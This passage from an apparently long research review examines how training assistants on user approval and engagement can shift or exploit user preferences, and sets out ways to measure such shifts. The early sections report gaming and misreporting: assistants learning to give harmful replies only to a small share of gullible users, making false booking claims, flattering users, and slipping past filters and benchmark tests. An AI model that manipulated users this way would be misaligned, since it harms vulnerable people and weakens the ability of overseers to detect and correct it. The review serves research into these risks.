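Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where influence could in theory become more rewarding. Harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two steps. But training was unstable at that length, which they attribute to their method, so the result isn't good evidence that longer horizons are safe.

Most people who talk to a chatbot about drugs would not reward it for encouraging drug use. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% were gameable, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background and give them harmful replies, while it behaved properly with everyone else. It did so even when the background didn't describe these users as gullible.

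A model can earn more approval by targeting individual users than by treating everyone the same. Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up for sound advice and the other two for encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up, giving everyone encouragement earns 2, and giving each user what they reward earns 100. The same ability to adapt to individuals that makes an assistant useful also lets it exploit a small minority without losing approval from the rest.

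Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy setting.

They then had another language model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tested several versions of this filter, which often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to produce them from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false claims of success. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, which is harder for a filter or a user to notice than a false claim.

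The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users were gameable, the models' scores did not differ from the original's. Adding safety examples improved some scores, but the harmful behaviour remained. An investigator who poses only as a typical user can therefore miss behaviour that the assistant shows to only a few users.

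Other studies have mainly added evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues note that, at about the same time as their own work, Wen and colleagues found that training on human judgments can lead models to convince evaluators that wrong answers are right. Meta's heart experiment later showed a live assistant exploiting users' habits by saying goodbye too often, which is much milder than encouraging theft. The experiment's other two rewards probably helped keep the behaviour mild. But Han and colleagues broke down their live results by type of conversation, not by type of user, so those results could hide behaviour aimed at a small group.

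### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 passed the company's checks partly because users liked it. The rollout ran from April 24 to April 25. By April 27, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was wrong, and it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

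Besides the thumbs data, the update included changes to memory and the freshness of the data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs signal probably amplified the problem, because user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Meta saw a similar trade-off, with helpfulness falling as the weight on hearts rose. But neither of OpenAI's two accounts compares the update with a version trained without thumbs data, so we can't tell from them how much that signal contributed.

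User reactions had also shaped GPT-4o before April. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of training its models. Low's (2025) *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* reposts a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Sam Schechner and colleagues gave more detail. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. According to people who worked on the model, versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' replies.

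Before the April release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the results with users were good. Four employees told the *New York Times* that users in the trial were more likely to return to this version daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

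ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery almost immediately after everyone got the update. They may not have been typical of the users in the trial. Or people may enjoy a flattering reply when they judge it by itself but dislike the flattery once they notice it everywhere. Neither explanation requires anyone's tastes to have changed.

OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Measuring satisfaction over a longer period could penalise flattery that people tire of, but it could also reward a model for changing users in ways that make them more satisfied later.

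The rollback is a weak natural experiment because it replaced one sycophantic model with another, less extreme one. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, this included the March version. The more extreme model was also fully available for only a few days.

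### Choosing releases by how much people use them

OpenAI kept pursuing user reactions and regular use after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. The *Journal* reported that in December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

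OpenAI told the *Journal* that it balances user feedback with expert review and other safeguards, and that it had adjusted training so that feedback would not become too powerful. It told the *Times* that it tracks whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. This measure is reasonable, since people do abandon tools that don't help, but the April update also did well on it.

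Meta published a much more detailed account in March 2026. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. After the public launch in July 2024, the team tested eight new versions, each for seven days on randomly assigned users. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in *breadth*, meaning how regularly people in the whole group used the characters, and 19.4% in *depth*, meaning how much people used them if they used them at all.

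Depth can rise even if nobody sends more messages. If half of a group send 10 messages and the other half send 2, the average is 6, but if a new version drives away the lighter users, the average becomes 10. Departures alone would reduce breadth, but in version 11 breadth rose by 4.5% while depth rose by 18.2%, so that version did get people to use the characters more, at least for a week. A seven-day test can't show whether they came to want different things from the characters or whether the novelty wore off.

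The team kept the earlier conversation fixed and trained the model only on its final reply, so training optimized one reply at a time. The main reward came from paid annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. The week-long tests then compared whole versions of the model on engagement. Krueger and colleagues simulated this kind of outer selection, but here it involved real people and only eight versions over about nine months.

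Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes or tap a thumbs-up. They decided that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skip a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over useful questions.
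- Users tend to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Han and colleagues' farewells had the same origin.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have very different proportions of positive reactions from others, so the predictor can score the type of conversation instead of the quality of the reply.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation can influence the score for the latest reply.

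The team still used two of the predictions, whether users would continue and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to help select training examples. User reactions therefore still had some influence on the model, but it was under less pressure to maximise them.

Version 12 shows that an assistant can exploit a reward model without exploiting users. Its replies beat its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on a reward model based on user conversations, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on one based on internal conversations. The high win rate didn't carry over to real users, among whom breadth hardly moved and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it should keep such win rates below 65%.

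In the same project, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of annotators' choices from that month's batch but only 57.2% from October's. This drop doesn't show that users' tastes changed, because annotators rather than users made the choices, and the conversations and models had also changed. A reward model trained on all the data up to December agreed with 74.2% of the choices in both the September and December batches, which would have been hard to achieve if the annotators had reversed their tastes.

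### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o the following month and said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Some users said that no other model understood them as GPT-4o had.

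These people are the most plausible example here of users whose preferences changed. Nobody could have been attached to GPT-4o before it existed, and some became attached enough to fight for it. But their attachment may have come from an earlier wish for warmth and agreement, which GPT-4o satisfied better than anything else they had tried. They are also a tiny, self-selected group who remained after almost everyone else had moved on.

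Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what kind of replies these users preferred before using GPT-4o, and what they would have come to prefer without it. OpenAI's accounts contain no such measurements. Meta's two studies tracked hearts, engagement and annotators' choices, but not users' preferences before and after exposure. The study by Williams and colleagues had no real users.

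## Choosing measures that separate wants from beliefs, skills and rating habits

A good measure of preferences changes when, and only when, the preferences change. No single measure meets this standard. The table shows what happens to some common measures when a user's preferences stay the same but something else about her changes.

| Measure | Her rating standard loosens | She trusts the assistant more | She gets better at asking |
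|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of new replies | Rises | Often rises | Rises |
| Ratings of saved replies | Rises | May rise | No change |
| Choices between saved replies | No change | May change | No change |
| What she would pay or wait for access | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Whom she consults | No change | Moves towards the assistant | Moves towards the assistant |

### Rating scales

Researchers usually start with ratings, which are cheap to collect and which developers already have. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate an assistant after every conversation in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used three scales from 0 to 100: "dislike" to "like", "boring" to "engaging", and "unhelpful" to "helpful". Three scales are more informative than a single star rating because a user may find an assistant more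 engaging without finding it more helpful.

Mood affects all such ratings. In *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs*, Williams and Rhodes (2023) advise researchers to ask how people feel during an activity or immediately after it, since people are bad at recalling past feelings. Researchers also need to know the person's mood beforehand, or they may attribute a bad mood to the activity when the person was already in one. A single mood rating just before the activity may reflect anticipation of it, so Williams and Rhodes recommend taking several over the day.

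Mitchell and colleagues warn that, without proper validation, a language model's estimates of users' attitudes from chat logs are only weak approximations that depend on the context. Asking users directly may reveal attitudes that the logs miss, since a user can be attached to an assistant without ever mentioning it.

### Rating the same replies again

A higher rating in July than in January could mean the replies got better or the user became more generous. An *anchor set* helps tell these apart. It is a fixed collection of saved replies or choices that the same people judge again at later dates.

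Suppose a user rates an assistant's replies on a seven-point scale. In January her ratings average 5.0, and the investigator saves the replies. In July the investigator mixes the saved replies, unlabelled, with the assistant's latest ones and asks her to rate them all. She gives the latest replies an average of 6.0 and the January replies an average of 5.8.

apparent gain = 6.0 − 5.0 = 1.0

improvement in the replies = 6.0 − 5.8 = 0.2

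change in her standard = 5.8 − 5.0 = 0.8

Only a fifth of the apparent gain came from better replies. "Change in her standard" is a convenient name for the other 0.8, but changes in her beliefs or preferences could also have raised her rating of the January replies. One user's scores can't show whether the assistant caused the change.

The calculation assumes that her standard loosened equally for old and new replies. That assumption may fail near the top of the scale. If she would have given some of the new replies an 8 had the scale allowed it, her ratings understate the improvement.

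A user's memory can distort her ratings in two ways. She may recognise a January reply and repeat her old score, which would hide a change in what she wants. Or she may remember that the advice worked and score the reply higher for that reason. Including saved replies to other people's requests helps, because she hasn't seen those before.

A good mood in July would raise a user's scores for both old and new replies, and the calculation would count the increase as a change in her standard. Spreading the ratings over several days makes this error less likely.

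Changes in fashion have the opposite effect. A phrase that seemed fresh in January may irritate everybody by July, and some of the facts may be out of date. The January replies then lose points, so the calculation overstates the improvement and understates how generous the user has become. The investigator can estimate this effect by having people who don't use the assistant rate the January replies in both months.

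### Response shift

Quality-of-life researchers have studied this problem for decades, partly because some patients with life-threatening diseases report a stable or even improving quality of life. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term *response shift* to a 1979 education study by Howard and colleagues. After a programme meant to make them less dogmatic, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic, although they said in interviews that the programme had done them good. Howard attributed the higher ratings to a change in their idea of what counts as dogmatic, brought about by the programme.

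In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz described three ways in which the meaning of a person's self-ratings can change. The health examples below come from Vanier and colleagues:

- *Recalibration* is a change in the person's internal standard. Someone rates her back pain 5 out of 10, then suffers the far worse pain of renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain 3. Similarly, a user who has tried several worse assistants might raise her score for the same reply from 5 to 6.
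- *Reprioritisation* is a change in how much each component matters. After a car crash that causes permanent disability, relationships may matter more to someone's quality of life than physical functioning does. A user might come to care more about warmth and less about accuracy.
- *Reconceptualisation* is a change in what the person takes the question to be about. After a depression, someone may count exhaustion as part of mental health. A user who once took a "good reply" to mean a correct one might now mean one that keeps her company.

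Researchers who want to know whether a treatment improved patients' health often need to correct for recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation. Someone studying assistants mainly needs to correct for recalibration. Reprioritisation is a change in preferences, which is what the investigator is looking for. Reconceptualisation may be one too, though it could also be a new belief about what the assistant is for. Applying all the health researchers' corrections could therefore remove the effect under study.

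These shifts are common but usually modest. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, and 130 of them detected at least one response shift. But the studies tested 4,868 possible effects and found a shift in only 793 (16.3%). Most median effects for recalibration were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, while those for the other two kinds rarely exceeded 0.15. If users' scores had a standard deviation of one point, a typical recalibration would be 0.2 to 0.3 points, much less than the 0.8 in the invented example.

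These figures come from health research, so they are only a rough guide for studies of assistants. If the pattern carries over, changes in what users care about will be harder to detect than changes in how generously they rate. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

### Asking people to look back

Howard and colleagues proposed a correction called the *then-test*. After giving her July rating, the user rates how good the assistant was in January, using her present standard. The July rating minus this look-back rating estimates the real improvement, and the difference between the look-back and original January ratings estimates recalibration. If the user in the example remembered the January replies perfectly, she would rate them 5.8, and the then-test would give the same result as the anchor set.

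A then-test asks people to look back and rate how they were before. It is meant to remove the inconsistency that arises when people's standards change between their first and final ratings, and it assumes that they look back using the same standard as for the final rating they have just given. They don't always do so. In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015), 24 cancer patients thought aloud as they answered questions before radiotherapy and at the end of it, typically about six weeks later. At the end, they also looked back at how they had been before treatment. The patients' standards of comparison differed between the look-back and the final rating in 83 cases, slightly more than the 70 between the first and final ratings.

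The patients' memories were also a problem. Only 60 of 162 look-back answers referred to the same period as the original answer and described it similarly. One man rated his earlier health 5 because he had just given his present health a 5.

People may also infer what the past was like from a theory about how they must have changed. If someone expects six months with an assistant to have helped her, she may conclude that things were worse at the start. *Assessment of two different types of bias* found that medical students who could directly compare their "then" and "now" ratings rated their past performance slightly lower than those who couldn't. An anchor set is better wherever the old replies still exist, because the user judges the replies rather than her memory of them.

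### Vignettes and measurement invariance

When an experience can't be saved and shown again, such as a year of companionship, researchers can use *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of invented cases that people rate on the same scale as their own experience. One might read, "Anna asks an assistant to check a contract. It is friendly and finds two of the three mistakes." If a user rates Anna's assistant higher in July than in January, the user's standard has probably loosened.

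Vignettes can also replace the original scale. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* compared each answer with the same person's ratings of three vignettes. An answer can match one of those ratings, fall between two of them, or lie above or below all three, which gives seven possible positions. A position such as "above Anna's assistant but below Ben's" keeps its meaning even if the user has started rating everyone more generously.

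*Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* explains the method's two assumptions. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone takes a description to represent the same level. This could fail if a user has learned how serious a missed mistake in a contract can be and so reads Anna's case differently in July. *Response consistency* means that people judge the invented case by the criteria they use for themselves. This could fail if the user forgives her own assistant things that she wouldn't forgive Anna's.

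Both assumptions can fail. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested them in eight countries and found that neither held between countries, although vignette equivalence held within some of them. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* used vignettes over time to look for response shift, and raised doubts about the method's reliability. It found that meeting one assumption can make the other harder to meet. A detailed description helps everyone picture the same case, but also makes the invented person less like the reader, who may then judge that person differently.

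A third approach is statistical. A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* over time if people with the same underlying attitude would give the same answers in January and July. To test this, an investigator asks a group of users several questions on each date and fits a model such as:

score on a question = baseline + weight × overall satisfaction + error

Each question has its own baseline and weight. According to Sawatzky and colleagues, researchers interpret a change in the baseline as a sign of recalibration, a change in the weight as a sign of reprioritisation, and a weight that falls to zero or rises from it as a sign of reconceptualisation. For example, if the weight on "the assistant is warm" doubles while the weight on "the assistant is accurate" halves, warmth may now matter more to these users.

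The weights describe the group, so they can't show whether one user has changed. The method also misses uniform changes in how generously people rate. If everyone becomes half a point more generous on every question, the analysis counts this as half a point more satisfaction. Detecting this requires a fixed reference, such as a set of saved replies.

### Choosing between saved replies

A user who starts to rate every reply more generously, like the person in Carroll and colleagues' example who had only become easier to please, will still choose the same reply when shown two.

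Each pair of replies should differ in one respect, such as frankness, and match in accuracy and length. The investigator should randomise the order and hide which system wrote each reply. If a user's choices then shift from the frank replies to the encouraging ones, neither looser standards nor better prompting can explain the shift. But a change in her beliefs still could, for instance if she now thinks encouragement will make her a better writer. To rule that out, the investigator needs a separate test that gives her information about what works.

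People also change their answers for no apparent reason. The best available check is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), where people compared replies to their own ChatGPT requests. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same saved pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers:

| First judgement | Favoured the same reply three days later |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
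| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Some of the mismatches may have been ties, since people could also answer "about the same". Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but it is unlikely that a third of their preferences really changed in three days.

The woman who picked 4 encouraging comments out of 10 in January and 8 in July may not have changed her preferences. Suppose she has a stable favourite in every pair but picks it only 80% of the time. She will then make the same choice twice on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, as in the study. Over ten pairs, the number of encouraging comments she picks will change by 4 or more about 5% of the time, even though her preferences stay the same. Ten choices by one person are therefore weak evidence. If 500 such people each judge ten pairs twice, their random changes largely cancel out, and the average number of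 encouraging comments picked typically changes by less than 0.1.

Ratings can also change when people repeat them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, then did so again after a substantial delay. They gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was 0.33 points. Judging similarity involves less personal taste than judging which reply is better, so repeated ratings of quality may well be less consistent.

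Users repeat their choices more consistently when their preferences are strong, but if 95% of them already choose the encouraging reply in a pair, the study can detect little further shift towards it. Pairs that divide opinion can show a shift in either direction, but responses to them may be noisier, so the study needs more such pairs.

### Liking and wanting: what people will pay or wait for

Choices between replies don't show how strongly someone wants to use the assistant in the first place. To measure that, it helps to separate *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* gives addiction as the main exception, because an addict may crave a drug long after it has stopped giving pleasure.

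A thumbs-up mostly reflects how much someone liked a reply, while coming back the next day reflects wanting, along with habit and need. Researchers who measure only liking could therefore miss the effect of training an assistant to keep users coming back.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking with ratings that people gave after each conversation. To measure wanting, they asked people each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". At the start and end of the month, people also rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this". Over the four weeks, liking and wanting diverged for an assistant designed to build a relationship. Sadness is only an indirect sign of wanting, because someone who can open an assistant at any hour may want it badly without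 ever having to miss it.

Researchers can also ask what people would pay for the assistant, as Kirk and colleagues did in a preliminary study, where answers could range from £0 to £30 for a month's access. To name a price, people have to weigh the assistant against other things they could buy, and their answer doesn't depend on what they mean by "very engaging". But it depends on their income, what rival services cost and how much work they can get done with the assistant. A user who has become more skilled might offer twice as much even if their tastes haven't changed. Comparing what users would pay for a frank version and an encouraging version reduces this problem, because skill and income affect both prices.

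People can also name any price if they never have to pay it. To prevent this, an investigator can ask for the most a user would pay for access to the assistant, draw a price at random, and sell her access at the random price if it is no higher than hers. Her answer then affects whether she gets access but not what she pays, so she has no reason to exaggerate or bargain.

When money isn't a useful measure of wanting, investigators can use time or effort. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes an experiment in which people could press keys to keep a face on the screen for longer. Heterosexual men rated beautiful male and female faces as equally attractive, but worked harder to keep looking at the female ones. Similarly, an investigator could let a user choose between an immediate reply from a rival assistant and a reply from her usual assistant after a two-minute wait.

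Effort and stated wanting aren't interchangeable. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, researchers gave people drugs that act on the brain's dopamine or opioid systems. The drugs affected how much physical effort people made for a reward, but not how much they said they wanted or liked it. An investigator who used only questions could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who used only an effort task, even with the same participants.

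Kirk and colleagues included a small effort test at the end of their study, when people could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. Those who chose to had much higher average sadness scores (65.6 against 35.9), which suggests that the two measures capture something in common. But people are often polite to machines, so some may have said goodbye out of politeness.

### Whom people consult

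The most realistic test is to see whom someone turns to with a problem. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people to choose between an AI and a person for emotional support. Investigators can give such choices real consequences by having each participant decide whom to consult about twenty problems, then arranging one of those consultations, picked at random. Participants don't know which choice will be carried out, so they have a reason to take them all seriously.

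This measure depends on circumstances more than the others do. A woman who asks an assistant about a rash at two in the morning may prefer to ask her doctor but be unable to reach them at that hour. She may also think that the assistant knows more, or worry less about being judged. Investigators should therefore offer alternatives that are equally quick and cheap, and ask participants how good they expect each one to be.

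Researchers can also tell some participants that a piece of advice came from an AI and others that the same advice came from a person, then correct this afterwards. If the label makes no difference but encouraging wording does, people have a taste for the style rather than for AI as such. If only the label matters, they may have a taste for AI or a belief about it, and measuring their expectations helps to distinguish the two.

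Habit is easier to detect. Suppose someone opens the assistant ten times a day but picks a friend when she is shown both options and has to choose. Her daily use then overstates how much she prefers the assistant.

### What people want to want

A user might choose the encouraging comment eight times out of ten and still wish she preferred frank ones. An investigator can check by asking whether she would like to care about praise more, less, or about as much as she does now. This question measures the commitments and values in Kanwal and Tran's model more directly than a choice between two replies does. Investigators could also measure the model's most abstract layer with the standard values questionnaires that Mitchell and colleagues list.

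Answers to such questions may reflect what people think they ought to say, since few will admit to wanting more flattery. An assistant could also change these higher-level wishes, so that a user who regretted her love of praise in January is proud of it by July. The investigator therefore needs to ask in January as well, preferably before the user has tried the assistant. If her wishes and her choices have both changed, reporting only the July answers would make it look as if she had always approved of what she now chooses.

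### How much preferences change anyway

For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to find out how ordinary events change people's preferences. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, on topics such as food, daily rhythms, planning and risk. They also named something new they expected to do before the next survey, and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated those six again.

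For 470 events that took place or were under way, the researchers counted how often between two and five of the six ratings had moved:

| Size of movement on the seven-point scale | Share of events |
|---|---|
| At least 1 point | 69.6% |
| At least 2 points | 45.7% |
| At least 3 points | 17.5% |
| At least 4 points | 6.6% |

The researchers treat a shift that meets the 3-point threshold as a real change of preference. They estimate that between 13.2% and 21.9% of ratings shifted that far, allowing for sampling error, and those ratings moved by 3.64 points on average. If preferences can change this much in two weeks, a six-month study of an assistant needs a comparison group to distinguish the assistant's effects from changes that would have happened without it.

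But these rates of drift don't apply to preferences in general. The participants picked the six preferences because they thought the event might affect them, and the table doesn't cover the 52 fixed items. Almost all the participants were under 40, and 86.9% worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may have had unusual experience of both rating things and using AI.

The figures in the table also include noise. Suppose nobody's preferences change, but each rating has a one-in-three chance of moving by a point when someone repeats it, as in the similarity judgements. After about 65% of events, between two and five of the six ratings would then move, which is close to the 69.6% that Li and colleagues found. The 3-point figure is harder to explain as noise, because about 13% of all ratings would have to move by three points or more by chance. Cancelled events could help to settle this,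 because any movement after them must come from noise or from something else in people's lives. Li and colleagues left these events out of their main estimate but have released the data.

Noise creates a further trap for anyone who studies extreme users. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether an assistant can win over people who dislike encouragement, and selects those who picked only 1 encouraging comment out of 10 in January. Some really dislike encouragement that much, while others happened to pick fewer than they usually would. In July the second group will tend to return to normal, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. If nobody's preferences have changed, the expected result is:

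expected July score = group average + *r* × (January score − group average)

Here *r* is the correlation between people's scores on the two dates. If the average user picks 5 encouraging comments and *r* is 0.6, the selected users will pick 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6 in July. They will seem to have moved 1.6 pairs towards encouragement without changing their minds.

The investigator can largely avoid this by selecting users with one set of pairs and measuring their starting point with a second set, which the users judge on another day that January. Chance picks in the first set then don't affect the starting point. The investigator can also select equally extreme people who won't use the assistant and measure how much their choices change by July.

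## Assigning people to different assistants at random

A randomised trial is the closest an investigator can get to seeing what the same person would want after using each assistant. People are assigned to assistants by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. If the groups want different things at the end, either the assistants caused the difference or it arose from the random assignment, and the investigator can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference that large.

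Following a single group isn't enough to show that an assistant changed what its users want. *PAIR* (2026) describes people who used a companion-like assistant for two weeks. Their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, while their messages got shorter. Some had learned to phrase things differently, one had started sharing less after repetitive advice, and one couldn't tell whether the system had improved or she had got better at using it. Comparing them with a second group that used a different assistant over the same two weeks would have cancelled out anything that happened equally to both groups.

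### Varying the assistant rather than its use

In the obvious trial, where half the participants get an assistant and the rest are asked to do without, people know which group they are in, and those in the no-AI group may use an assistant anyway. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' four-week UK trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the year before it began. If 30% of a no-AI group quietly use a similar assistant, a true shift of 0.30 points will look like 0.21.

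Six months with an assistant also changes people's skills, beliefs and routines, any of which could make them consult it more often than the no-AI group would.

The comparison is cleaner when everyone gets an assistant and only its behavior differs between the two groups. Both groups then spend similar amounts of time with it, pick up similar skills and answer the same surveys at the same time of year. The investigator doesn't have to tell participants how the assistants differ, so their expectations are less likely to affect the results.

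However, comparing two assistants also cancels out any shift that both cause. In the invented example of the woman who judged comments on her writing, the assistant shifted her choices by 3 pairs compared with no AI but by only 1 compared with a neutral assistant. A trial of the two assistants alone would have missed the 2-pair shift that both caused.

### The groups a trial needs

The choice of groups depends on the question. For an assistant that affirms whatever its users say, an investigator might include:

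| Comparison group | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The same model with the affirmation removed | The effect of affirmation |
| The same model, made to challenge users | The effect of affirming people instead of challenging them |
| Versions that affirm more or less strongly | Whether more affirmation has more effect |
| One session, then only surveys | The effect of repeated use |
| No assistant | The effect of having the assistant at all |

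The best way to find out what training on user reactions does to people is to compare a model that had this training with the same model without it. Meta's heart experiment made this comparison but didn't measure users' preferences. Researchers in the four trials below followed people for five days to four weeks, but they set the assistants' behavior directly or told participants what to talk about. The trials are therefore evidence about how certain styles and topics affect users, whether or not training on user reactions would produce them.

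A *common test period* at the end, when every group gets the same assistant, would help to separate changes in the users from differences between the assistants. Suppose one group uses an encouraging assistant for six months and another uses a frank one. In month 6, the first group rates its assistant 5.6 out of 7 and the second group rates its assistant 5.2, which may only mean that encouraging replies are nicer to read. In month 7, both groups get the same new assistant, and the first group rates it 5.1 and the second 5.4. Since the assistant is now the same, the encouraging one has left its users 0.3 points harder to please than the frank one has. Part of that gap may be a reaction to the switch, so the test period should last several weeks.

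None of the four trials included a common test period, but some asked every group about the same thing, such as how likely people were to seek AI companionship in future. Questions about "your assigned chatbot" are less informative about changes in users, because each group is judging a different chatbot.

People also bring their earlier experience of AI into a trial. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had AI companions while they used a generic chatbot for a month. Their view of their own companion strongly predicted their view of the new chatbot, and the two views became more alike from the third week. Random assignment balances these earlier experiences between groups on average, but it can't remove them. A trial that gives long-standing users a few more minutes a day measures only the effect of the added minutes, so it can't show how their earlier use affected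 them.

### Warmer assistants: falling appeal, rising attachment

Kirk and colleagues varied how hard an assistant tried to build a relationship with its user. They added a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers, to a language model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, with the assistant seeking a relationship in one and avoiding it in the other. They multiplied the vector by five numbers between −1 and +1 to produce five versions of the model, from coldest to warmest, with 0 leaving the model unaltered.

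Steering has a practical advantage over written instructions, because participants can't easily get the model to drop its assigned style. When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation, steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given written instructions. However, sycophancy scores rose with warmth, from 36.9% for the coldest model to 88.6% for the warmest, over a slightly wider range of warmth than the trial used. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

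The researchers enrolled 2,028 UK adults and asked them to talk with their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and gave the model a memory of past conversations for half of the participants. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and dropout didn't differ between the groups.

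In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth and last session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or 3.2 points in total, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points per session, or 3.6 in total. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from higher ratings of the cold models.

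The falling ratings for the warm models look like *habituation*, a weaker response to something after repeated exposure. They are evidence against the idea that a warm assistant makes its users easier to please. Users of the cold models are more likely to have become easier to please, since their ratings rose over the month. They may have come to enjoy a businesslike style, or learned to have better conversations with it.

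Both groups might also have come to see their own model as normal. Someone who talks with a warm model every day may stop giving it extra points for warmth, and someone with a cold model may stop taking points off. Their ratings would then converge even if everyone's tastes stayed the same. A test period in which both groups use the same new assistant could help here. If the warm models had raised people's standards, their former users should rate the new assistant lower than the other group does. If people had only tired of one model's mannerisms, both groups should rate it about equally.

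When the researchers fitted a separate trend for each person, not everyone followed the average, and liking rose over the month for 59% of participants across all the versions. Ratings of helpfulness stayed stable and differed by only 0.22 points between warm and cold models, so there is no sign that people became more generous in all their ratings.

The study measured wanting by how sad people felt at the end of each week's conversations. People with warm models averaged 6 points higher than people with cold ones. Sadness also rose in every group, by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study as well as four weeks of growing attachment.

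For 23% of participants, sadness rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a warm model instead of a cold one leads to one additional person with this pattern. The number falls to 11 when warm models with emotional topics are compared with cold models with political ones. The classification counts any rise or fall, so it includes people who hardly changed.

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment on a live language-model service that hints at how this might look in everyday use. Some users had an assistant with a relationship-building persona for 18 days. The persona increased the number of sessions by 3.4% in the first six days, 25.4% in the next six and 30.4% in the last six, while its effect on total time shrank from 9.3% to 2.6%. By these figures, the average session went from roughly 6% longer than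 in the comparison group to about 21% shorter. However, the growth in the session effect passes only a lenient statistical test. The users also still had the persona at the time, so the figures don't show whether they would have kept coming back as often to a different assistant.

### Whether a month of warmth made people want AI companionship

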